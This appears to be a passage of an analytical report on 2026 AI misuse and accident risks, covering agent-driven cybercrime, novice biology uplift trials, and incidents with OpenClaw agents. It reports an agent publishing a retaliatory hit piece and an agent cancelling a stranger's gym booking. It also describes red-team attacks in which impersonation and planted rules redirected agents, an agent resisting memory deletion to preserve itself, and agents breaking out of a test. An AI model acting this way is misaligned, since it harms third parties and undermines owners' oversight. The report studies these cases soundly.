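Even so, the cases largely support the claim that agents can make up for a lack of patience and accomplices. Agents kept trying for a day at a time and did work that would once have required a gang. The evidence that they can make up for a lack of skill is weaker but growing.

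### From theft to catastrophe

None of these campaigns is known to have killed anyone, but that reflects what the criminals wanted more than what they could have done. Nearly all of them seem to have been after money, which gave them good reason to keep their victims in business and little reason to shut down an ambulance service. Nobody knows how different the record would be if people who wanted to kill had used the same agents.

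Killing people through a computer also takes more technical work than getting into it. Copying a hospital's records may injure nobody. To cause many deaths, an attacker would have to disable something that people depend on to stay alive, for long enough that staff couldn't manage without it. The Taiwan campaign reached providers of emergency services, but the harm Acronis confirmed was stolen data. An agent might do more harm in a hospital than its owner intended if it destroyed files by mistake, as one did during the card theft.

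Losses from the known campaigns are far below the billion dollars in California's law. If the thief in Sela's case had taken $1,000 from each of the 600,000 stolen cards, the loss would have been $600 million. Real fraud would almost certainly yield much less, because banks block cards and many card numbers never sell. Even if agents make break-ins easier, a thief still needs contacts and time to sell what they steal.

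In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Futurism reported the same month that Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The attackers used Binance's own AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On that view, the attackers benefited from a powerful tool that their victim had installed. One could reply that if the theft would have failed without the tool, AI contributed to all of the $6.3 billion, however much human work came first.

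The disagreement is about how to divide the credit, which matters little for judging what non-experts can do. State hackers who spend months on an operation are about as far from a beginner with an agent as attackers get. The theft shows that computer crime can cause losses above the legal threshold and that a victim's own AI can be a weak point, but it is poor evidence that an ordinary criminal could do the same.

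An ordinary criminal would have a better chance if a large part of the internet shared one flaw. In the October campaign, a typical success took the agents about 23 hours because they had to look for a way into each site separately. With a shared flaw, an attacker could find the way in once and reuse it on every site that had the flaw. Agents would speed up both the repeated break-ins and whatever the attacker did once inside. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted hidden access on three servers within 13 minutes.

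Such a case nearly happened on 21 October 2026. The developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, October 2026). Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that criminals with AI would attack before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

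Five days later, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026). The most likely reason is that the people who found the flaws first wanted them fixed. Website owners therefore had a fix almost as soon as criminals could target the flaws, and some of the largest sites reduced their exposure in the meantime. Five days is a short time, though, and quiet intrusions can take weeks to discover.

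If a criminal's agent had found the flaws first, there would have been no warning and no fix to install. The first result would probably still have been theft and disruption on an enormous scale, with deaths only where hospitals or other vital services depended on the affected machines. If computer crime produces the first misuse catastrophe by California's definition, it will more likely do so by causing a billion dollars in losses than by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

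## Whether agents put mass killing within a non-expert's reach

A biological attack is the usual example of how one person could harm millions, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. A hacker has to get into each hospital's computers, and a gunman has to be present at each shooting, but an epidemic could reach another continent without further action by the person who started it. The case that misuse could kill millions therefore depends heavily on whether AI can help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

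### Four hurdles

An attacker would need knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and secrecy, and having one does little to supply the others. Knowledge covers everything that can be written down. Hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, is what laboratory workers learn by doing the work, such as recognising at a glance that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. Materials include equipment and somewhere to use it, and some suppliers check what their customers order. Secrecy means hiding all of this from colleagues, neighbours and the police, probably for months. It also makes the other three harder to get, because a person in hiding can't ask an experienced colleague why something went wrong.

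An AI agent lowers the first hurdle most, because language models are best at answering questions and making plans. It can help with hands-on skill by looking at photographs and suggesting what to try next, but it can't handle the instruments. It can search catalogues and place orders, though the supplier may still refuse. It helps with secrecy by replacing accomplices who might talk, but the company running the model may be able to read the conversation unless the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

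### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site put 153 beginners in a real laboratory in Massachusetts to measure how much AI helped them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. No participant had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so as a group they probably knew more than the general public.

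The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had the same five goals, which together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. They got no instructions and had to work out which items in the stockroom they needed. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

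The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five of the 76 people without AI completed them (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

People with AI did better at some of the tasks. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

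Because so few people finished, the main result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

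A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a tenfold benefit from those models is very unlikely. The trial also did not test two of the four hurdles, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to hide. They did each task separately, and the DNA work was simpler than it would be in practice. A person working alone in secret would presumably do worse, with or without AI.

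None of this is strong evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the participants used chat models from about eighteen months earlier and had to decide for themselves what to ask. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst frontier models could do, or of what would happen with better tools built around them. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current agents.

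### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the weak result is that text can't teach hands-on laboratory skills. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If this is the whole explanation, better models will help only a little until somebody connects them to laboratory robots.

A study of computer-based tasks at first seems to support it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were mostly of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, where AI gave no clear advantage in work with cells and glassware.

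Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert results. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them, apparently because the novices asked the wrong questions or ignored good answers. This limited misuse in 2025, but agents weaken that limit because they decide for themselves what to look up and check. For the computer-based part of the work, a beginner may do best by giving the agent a goal and not intervening.

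In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, published a different explanation of the laboratory result in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, especially in the DNA task, where models recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If bad advice explains much of the 2025 trial's result, that result is already somewhat less reassuring.

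Hands-on skill may also be a lower hurdle than experts assume. In the trial, cell culture was expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their laboratory experience that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers being inexperienced.

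Still, current models have not mastered all of the computer-based work. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) covers an October 2026 warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In the tests, models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

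AI probably helped novices in a laboratory only a little in mid-2025 and probably helps them more now, but nobody has measured how much more. A trial of beginners using a current agent would change the argument a great deal, whether 30% or 7% of them finished the core tasks.

### Known weapons and novel ones

AI companies have to decide whether a model is dangerous before such trials exist. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it explains in its account of Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

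OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and it treats the less powerful Sonnet 5.5 the same way.

Anthropic says its models have crossed CB-1, the threshold that concerns non-experts. But the threshold isn't tied to a specific success rate. "Meaningfully help" could describe the small benefit in the 2025 trial or one many times larger, so crossing the threshold doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon.

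Decisions about CB-2 have been closer. In the system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, in which the public gets Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and organisations have to apply for Mythos.

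Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a demanding scientific project with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. In one version, which involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

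Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents closely, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put the model above it. Each model does a little better than the last, and the company then makes a judgement. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in capability, and he doubts that Anthropic's method would reveal the jump beforehand.

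His doubt seems justified. A test of one model with a few dozen people measures what those people managed in two days, and a better scaffold or a cleverer user could appear a month after release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also points out that the decision depended heavily on exercises with human participants, which are slow to repeat. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that a single high threshold favours a verdict of "not crossed", because any missing evidence counts against crossing it. With intermediate levels, the company would have to justify not tightening precautions.

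### People who have tried

Experts have predicted mass killings with biological weapons before. In Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50%. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent Americans in the years after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with such a weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no terrorist had killed on anything like that scale with a biological weapon.

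Aum Shinrikyo had the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group discovered so far, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. He counts only one other known non-state effort to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax, the anthrax letters of 2001. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed what it believed was a deadly toxin from trucks near Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace. The spray was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained of the smell, and some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt. Aum's later attacks with chemical weapons were far deadlier.

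Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of these failures, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), based partly on interviews with former leaders of the cult. At its launch, Danzig said that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Aum was better equipped than a lone non-expert. It had money, premises, a trained virologist and several years without serious police interference, and it still failed. That is good evidence that motive and materials aren't enough. But the same facts also suggest that Aum had already overcome the obstacles an agent can do least about, and that it lacked someone to explain why its products didn't work. A patient adviser with expert knowledge might have helped Aum more than it would help a typical loner.

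Bleek concludes that the cult's leaders persisted through repeated setbacks, so at least one group had the patience that Amodei thinks most disturbed individuals lack.

Two known programmes are far too few to show how often people want mass death, and like Amodei's examples, they involve only people who were able to try. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mainly because the technology is hard, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. That may be right, but attacks would also be rare if hardly anyone wanted to carry one out.

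Trained people remain the obvious candidates to misuse agents for mass killing. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons. People with laboratory skills can use an agent's advice immediately and recognise when it is wrong.

### Many amateurs or a few professionals

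Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the argument about rare motives to its extreme by asking what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from ordinary materials. Governments can't watch everybody, and in a population of billions a few people would use such a weapon even if doing so greatly harmed them. Cities would be destroyed even though almost everyone wanted them to survive. He calls a world vulnerable if some level of technology would almost certainly devastate it unless people became much better at preventing attacks and at governing themselves globally. One of his examples is a do-it-yourself biology kit that lets anyone with basic training kill millions.

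Bostrom doesn't claim that our world is vulnerable, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that it is becoming more so. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson replies that he has never seen a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that societies make bad rules when they reason from extreme cases. His request for data is reasonable, though a trend in past deaths would be a poor guide to a technology that first works next year.

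Even if an attack becomes easier, amateurs don't automatically become the main danger. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compare a large number of weak actors with a small number of powerful ones. In their model an attacker has to pass N independent steps. The chance p(x) of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power x, and the number of attackers f(x) falls steeply as power increases. The share of the danger that comes from attackers of a given power is then proportional to

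f(x) × p(x)ᴺ.

In a hypothetical example, ten thousand amateurs and one well-funded laboratory are all trying to make a weapon, which takes five steps. An amateur has a 10% chance of passing each step, and the laboratory has a 90% chance. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.1 for the amateurs combined and 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for the laboratory, so the laboratory is about six times as likely to be the source of an attack. With one fewer step, the amateurs' figure rises to 1, while the laboratory's rises only to 0.66.

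AI could change who is dangerous, because an agent that does one step of an attack helps amateurs much more than professionals. But when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits everyone's chance of success. If an amateur has a one-in-a-million chance of completing one step, ten thousand amateurs can expect at most 0.01 successes between them, however much an agent helps with the other steps.

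Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that only highly resourced groups could make a disease capable of causing a global catastrophe. He says such a disease must be new to its victims' defences and also spread well, and nobody can calculate from a design how a new organism will spread in the real world. Its makers would have to test it, which he considers at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. In his view, more intelligence wouldn't help, because the necessary data don't exist until somebody collects them. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says place most of the danger with amateurs, but their model gives that result only when there are few steps.

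Montague's numbers are guesses, but his main point is persuasive for novel diseases. It applies much less to known ones, which he expects to be containable because doctors would recognise them and might already have vaccines. Even so, an outbreak could pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries long before anyone contained it. So a non-expert with a capable agent could more plausibly cause a large outbreak of a known disease than human extinction.

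### From ability to an annual risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, who also co-authored the laboratory trial, tries to estimate a probability from these considerations. He considers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He asks what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to plan, with no new precautions.

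| Righetti's estimates | Without that AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

He puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about 20%. The estimates therefore imply one serious attack roughly every 130 years without the AI help and every 19 years with it. His central estimate for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Most of that range is below the lowest cut-off commonly used for a global catastrophe. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median for the yearly chance with AI help was 0.6%.

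AI probably did not provide this much help in mid-2025, though the trial from that time can't quite rule it out. At the top of the trial's confidence interval, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, slightly more than ten percentage points. The best estimate is far lower, and the trial's tasks were easier than the real ones. No such measurement exists for late 2026.

In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because he assumes that those who become able are less likely to try. He estimates that about 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience would attempt to make a virus in a given year. For people with other science degrees, he estimates 0.03 in a million, or 0.06 with AI help. Amodei, by contrast, expects trained specialists to be less likely than other people to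 want mass death.

They could both be right if, as Amodei allows, violent people without training rarely choose a biological attack. But if all 981,000 people were as likely to try as Righetti's biologists, there would be about 0.3 attempts a year, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 6% instead of 1%. A laboratory trial can show how many people an agent makes capable of an attack, but not how many of them would try.

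## When an ordinary user's agent does harm nobody asked for

The risk of a deliberate attack depends on how many people would attempt one. But anyone who runs an agent for an ordinary purpose might cause harm by accident, and the number of such people grew quickly in 2026.

Most of the known accidents are minor. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up an agent to send him the news every morning. After he gave it access to his text messages, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd was using OpenClaw, a free scaffold for AI agents that people install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. Two better-known accidents also involved OpenClaw.

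### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month, according to his first post about the case, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). Because coding agents had been sending the project a surge of poor contributions, its volunteers accept new code only if a human involved can show that they understand it.

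In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Shambaugh, a maintainer, saw that the account belonged to an agent and rejected the code. The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, which accused him of gatekeeping and said that his prejudice was hurting the project (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The agent later published an apology, but the first post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

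AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's follow-up posts. In one, he charts the agent's activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. Such nonstop activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but somebody could still have told it to retaliate.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account, which the AI Incident Database also holds. The operator called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes, blog about its work and set itself timed reminders for almost everything. They switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. Their messages were usually five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a maintainer's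 comment, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

OpenClaw keeps a description of each agent's personality in a text file, which the agent can edit. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. The operator did not know when some of these lines had appeared. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

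Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their role, and nobody can check the file they published. But even by their own account, they had built a combative agent and barely supervised it.

The agent did limited harm to Shambaugh's reputation. He says in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from him that an AI had invented, and had to retract the article. The maintainers didn't accept the agent's code, and later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

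Shambaugh recognised that the author was an agent, knew how OpenClaw worked and quickly published his own account. He expects later victims to be less prepared.

### The gym waiting list

An Australian man named Andrew asked his agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into popular gym classes. The agent found that the gym's software let it book months further ahead than the rules allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent reported that it had cancelled the first person's place while testing what it could do, so Andrew was already third.

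Andrew told the agent to restore the stranger's place, but it couldn't, because the software let users cancel other people's places but not create places for them. With Andrew's approval, the agent then reported the flaw to the software's supplier.

Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew's question. The Next Web says it came before, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes it as the agent's response to him. If he asked first, he bears more of the blame. The security researcher Florian Roth points out that the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. But Andrew didn't ask the agent to remove anybody, and he tried to reverse the removal when he learned of it. Almost all the evidence comes from Andrew, who later deleted his blog post about the episode without saying why.

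It is unclear who would be liable. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web lists the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the faulty booking system. Existing law could hold a reckless user liable, but much depends on what the user authorised and what anyone could have foreseen.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents like these behave among strangers (*Agents of Chaos*). They gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, long-term memory, access to a chat server and almost complete control of their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases, one of which was a success.

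| What happened | What set it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wiped its own email set-up to protect a secret | An outsider pressed it to delete one email | Model, and a missing delete tool |
| An agent handed over 124 email records | An outsider invented a deadline | Model |
| An agent revealed a Social Security number | An outsider asked for the whole email | Model |
| Two agents talked for an hour, and one started programs that had no end | An outsider's routine-sounding requests | Model |
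| The email server stopped working | An outsider sent ten large attachments | Set-up, and a model that gave no warning |
| An agent's answers on Chinese politics broke off | Ordinary questions | Restrictions by the model's provider |
| An agent deleted memories and promised to leave the server | A researcher rejected every apology | Model |
| An agent erased its files and gave away control | An outsider used the owner's display name | Set-up, and a model that trusted the name |
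| One agent taught another to download papers | The researchers asked it to | None |
| An agent removed people from the server | An outsider planted rules in a shared document | Model and set-up |
| An agent sent a defamatory warning to its contacts | An outsider posed as the owner | Model and set-up |

Outsiders set off nine of the eleven cases, and few of their methods took much skill. One agent refused to give out a Social Security number but revealed it when the outsider asked for the full email that contained it. Another agent noticed when a researcher adopted its owner's name in an existing conversation, but it accepted the researcher's instructions when they came through a new private channel under that name.

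Better engineering would fix some of this. For example, an owner could store a permanent user ID in the agent's instructions and limit how much storage the agent may fill. The more basic problem is that a language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as the same kind of text. Shapira and colleagues argue that no model of this type can reliably tell instructions from information, so outsiders will keep finding ways to slip in commands.

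The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep strangers away from an agent's communication channels. Shapira and colleagues looked for what could go wrong and did not estimate how often it would. They also report five tests in which the agents mostly resisted. One agent rejected more than 14 variations on a set of disguised commands, and another refused to forge an email's sender however the researcher framed the request.

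The agents rarely worked for long on their own. Even when told to act autonomously, they tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions and seldom scheduled tasks unless told to. Rathbun's operator had told it to schedule nearly everything and to stop asking. Much of Rathbun's independence in the matplotlib case may therefore have come from the operator's instructions, which anyone could copy.

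### What agents can reach, and how many people run them

An agent can do only as much damage as its tools allow. Stein counted about 36 times as many public agent tools in February 2026 as in January 2025. These tools come in Model Context Protocol servers, small programs that connect an agent to an outside service. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same period.

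General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and early 2026. They are harder to police than narrow ones because a browser can reach a gym, a bank or a hospital, while a tool that sends cryptocurrency has an obvious use and risk. Agents are also helping to write the tools. The share of new packages with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

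Stein found public tools for managing medication and navigating drones, but few official ones for high-stakes work outside finance. Even in high-stakes jobs, the tools usually handled lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools, for instance, processed images rather than authorising prescriptions. The study had no data on the private tools that companies and public bodies build for themselves, which are the most likely to connect agents to critical equipment.

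Until autumn 2026, running an agent day and night took some technical skill. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, OpenAI introduced Dots later that month, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each Dot is always on and has its own computer in the cloud. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a Dot notices that a television its user bought has become cheaper, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

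It is hard to tell how many people run persistent agents. Moltbook, a social network for agents, registered 2.6 million in its first weeks, but one person can register many. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the site's activity.

In the summer of 2026, most people had never used an agent, according to a WIRED article that The Next Web cites, but that was before Muse and Dots came out.

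### From a lost gym place to a catastrophe

Nobody died in any of these cases, and the losses were tiny. An accident could do far more harm if the agent had access to a critical system. If a hospital's booking software had the same flaw as the gym's, an agent might cancel a stranger's operation to move its user up the list, and the stranger might die. To kill more than 50 people, the threshold in California's law, one agent would have to disrupt a service that many people depend on at once, such as a water supply or an emergency switchboard. An ordinary user's assistant has no legitimate reason to access such systems, but the gym agent also did something it shouldn't have done.

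Many agents might instead fail together, because many run on the same few models and a faulty update could make them all go wrong on the same day. If agents failed independently, and one in 10,000 wronged a stranger each year, ten million agents would wrong 1,000 people a year. Those cases would be spread over twelve months and many kinds of harm, and would be a problem for courts and insurers. Stein mentions the possibility that agents acting together could cause an "agent bank run". If ten million agents each moved $500 out of one bank after reading the same rumour, the bank would lose $5 billion in deposits within minutes. Stein describes such dangers as mostly theoretical so far.

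Harm could also pass from agent to agent. In the planted-rules case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to keep a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit at any time. Ash followed the rules about half the time, but always complied eventually if the researcher kept rewording them. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

Suppose every agent that follows a harmful instruction passes it to three others, and half of those follow it too. Each round then affects 1.5 times as many agents as the one before, and the twentieth round affects more than 3,000. If only 30% follow it, each round affects 0.9 times as many agents as the one before, and the instruction dies out. A fairly small improvement in resistance could therefore prevent a large outbreak.

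Agents can also make each other more cautious. One Claude agent in the study saw that another had moved files for a researcher and warned it that the request looked like manipulation. The other agent replied that it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no saved record of the new policy, so it may not have lasted. In another test, an agent refused to broadcast a message telling other agents to send their details to an outside address.

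All three routes become more dangerous if nobody is watching the agent. Andrew learned the same evening what his agent had done, and he intervened, while Rathbun's operator let the agent run for most of a week. As agents become more useful, more owners will probably behave like Rathbun's operator, because checking every step defeats the purpose of having an assistant.

### Whose side the accidents support

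Those who expect catastrophe to come from people running agents can point out that in every case a person chose the goal, granted the access and could have supervised more closely. Axios makes a similar observation about dozens of break-ins by agents, in which humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means. Official advice in Australia also focuses on users. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, responded to the gym case within a day by telling individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, limit their access and approve their actions (ASD, 2026).

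But ASD also describes the case as goal misalignment and refers to "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. Shambaugh likewise calls the attack on him misaligned behaviour, and thinks the agent probably treated him as an obstacle to its goal. On this view, the accidents are early and relatively harmless versions of what takeover researchers fear, since an agent that harms a stranger over a gym class could do much worse with more power and a harder task.

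The same incident can be both an accident and a case of misalignment, because misalignment can cause agent accidents. The word "rogue" adds to the confusion. In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says agents may go rogue when they take actions that their instructions did not spell out. Nearly every useful agent does that, because users do not want to dictate each step of a task such as booking a class.

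The accidents are weak evidence for takeover in particular. A takeover would need agents that pursue aims beyond their task, hide what they are doing or resist being stopped. The gym agent immediately told its user about the removal. Rathbun's account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Ash promised a researcher for over an hour that it would leave the server, but stayed when its owner told it to. It did refuse to delete its whole memory file, because it would cease to exist "as a coherent agent", but a few days later it erased its memory files for an impostor using its owner's name. Agents in AI companies' own tests have behaved in more worrying ways.

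The accidents also don't show that many people want to misuse agents, since Andrew didn't want to hurt anyone and Rathbun's operator probably didn't either. They do show how easy some kinds of misuse have become. Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack on him, because one person with a hundred such agents could now defame thousands of people without being traced. He is right that it hardly matters to the victims, but it matters a good deal for prevention. A way to trace agents to their owners would deter someone who meant harm, but would do little about an owner who had no idea that the agent might cause any.

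Accidents are best counted separately from misuse and takeover, because including them in either category would overstate the danger from malicious people or hostile AI systems. Accidents may already be the most common way agents harm strangers. A faulty update or a bank run that caused a billion dollars of damage would meet California's financial threshold for a catastrophe, so the first catastrophe by that measure could be one that no human or AI system intended.

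## What the 2026 incidents at AI companies show about takeover

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, when they should have been working alone on a test. OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test. People who fear takeover see the attack as a warning, while some of their critics see it as OpenAI's failure to secure its experiment.

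Most of what the public knows comes from two accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on the agents' own records. Hjalmar Wijk is Cotra's colleague at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

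### A test with impossible questions

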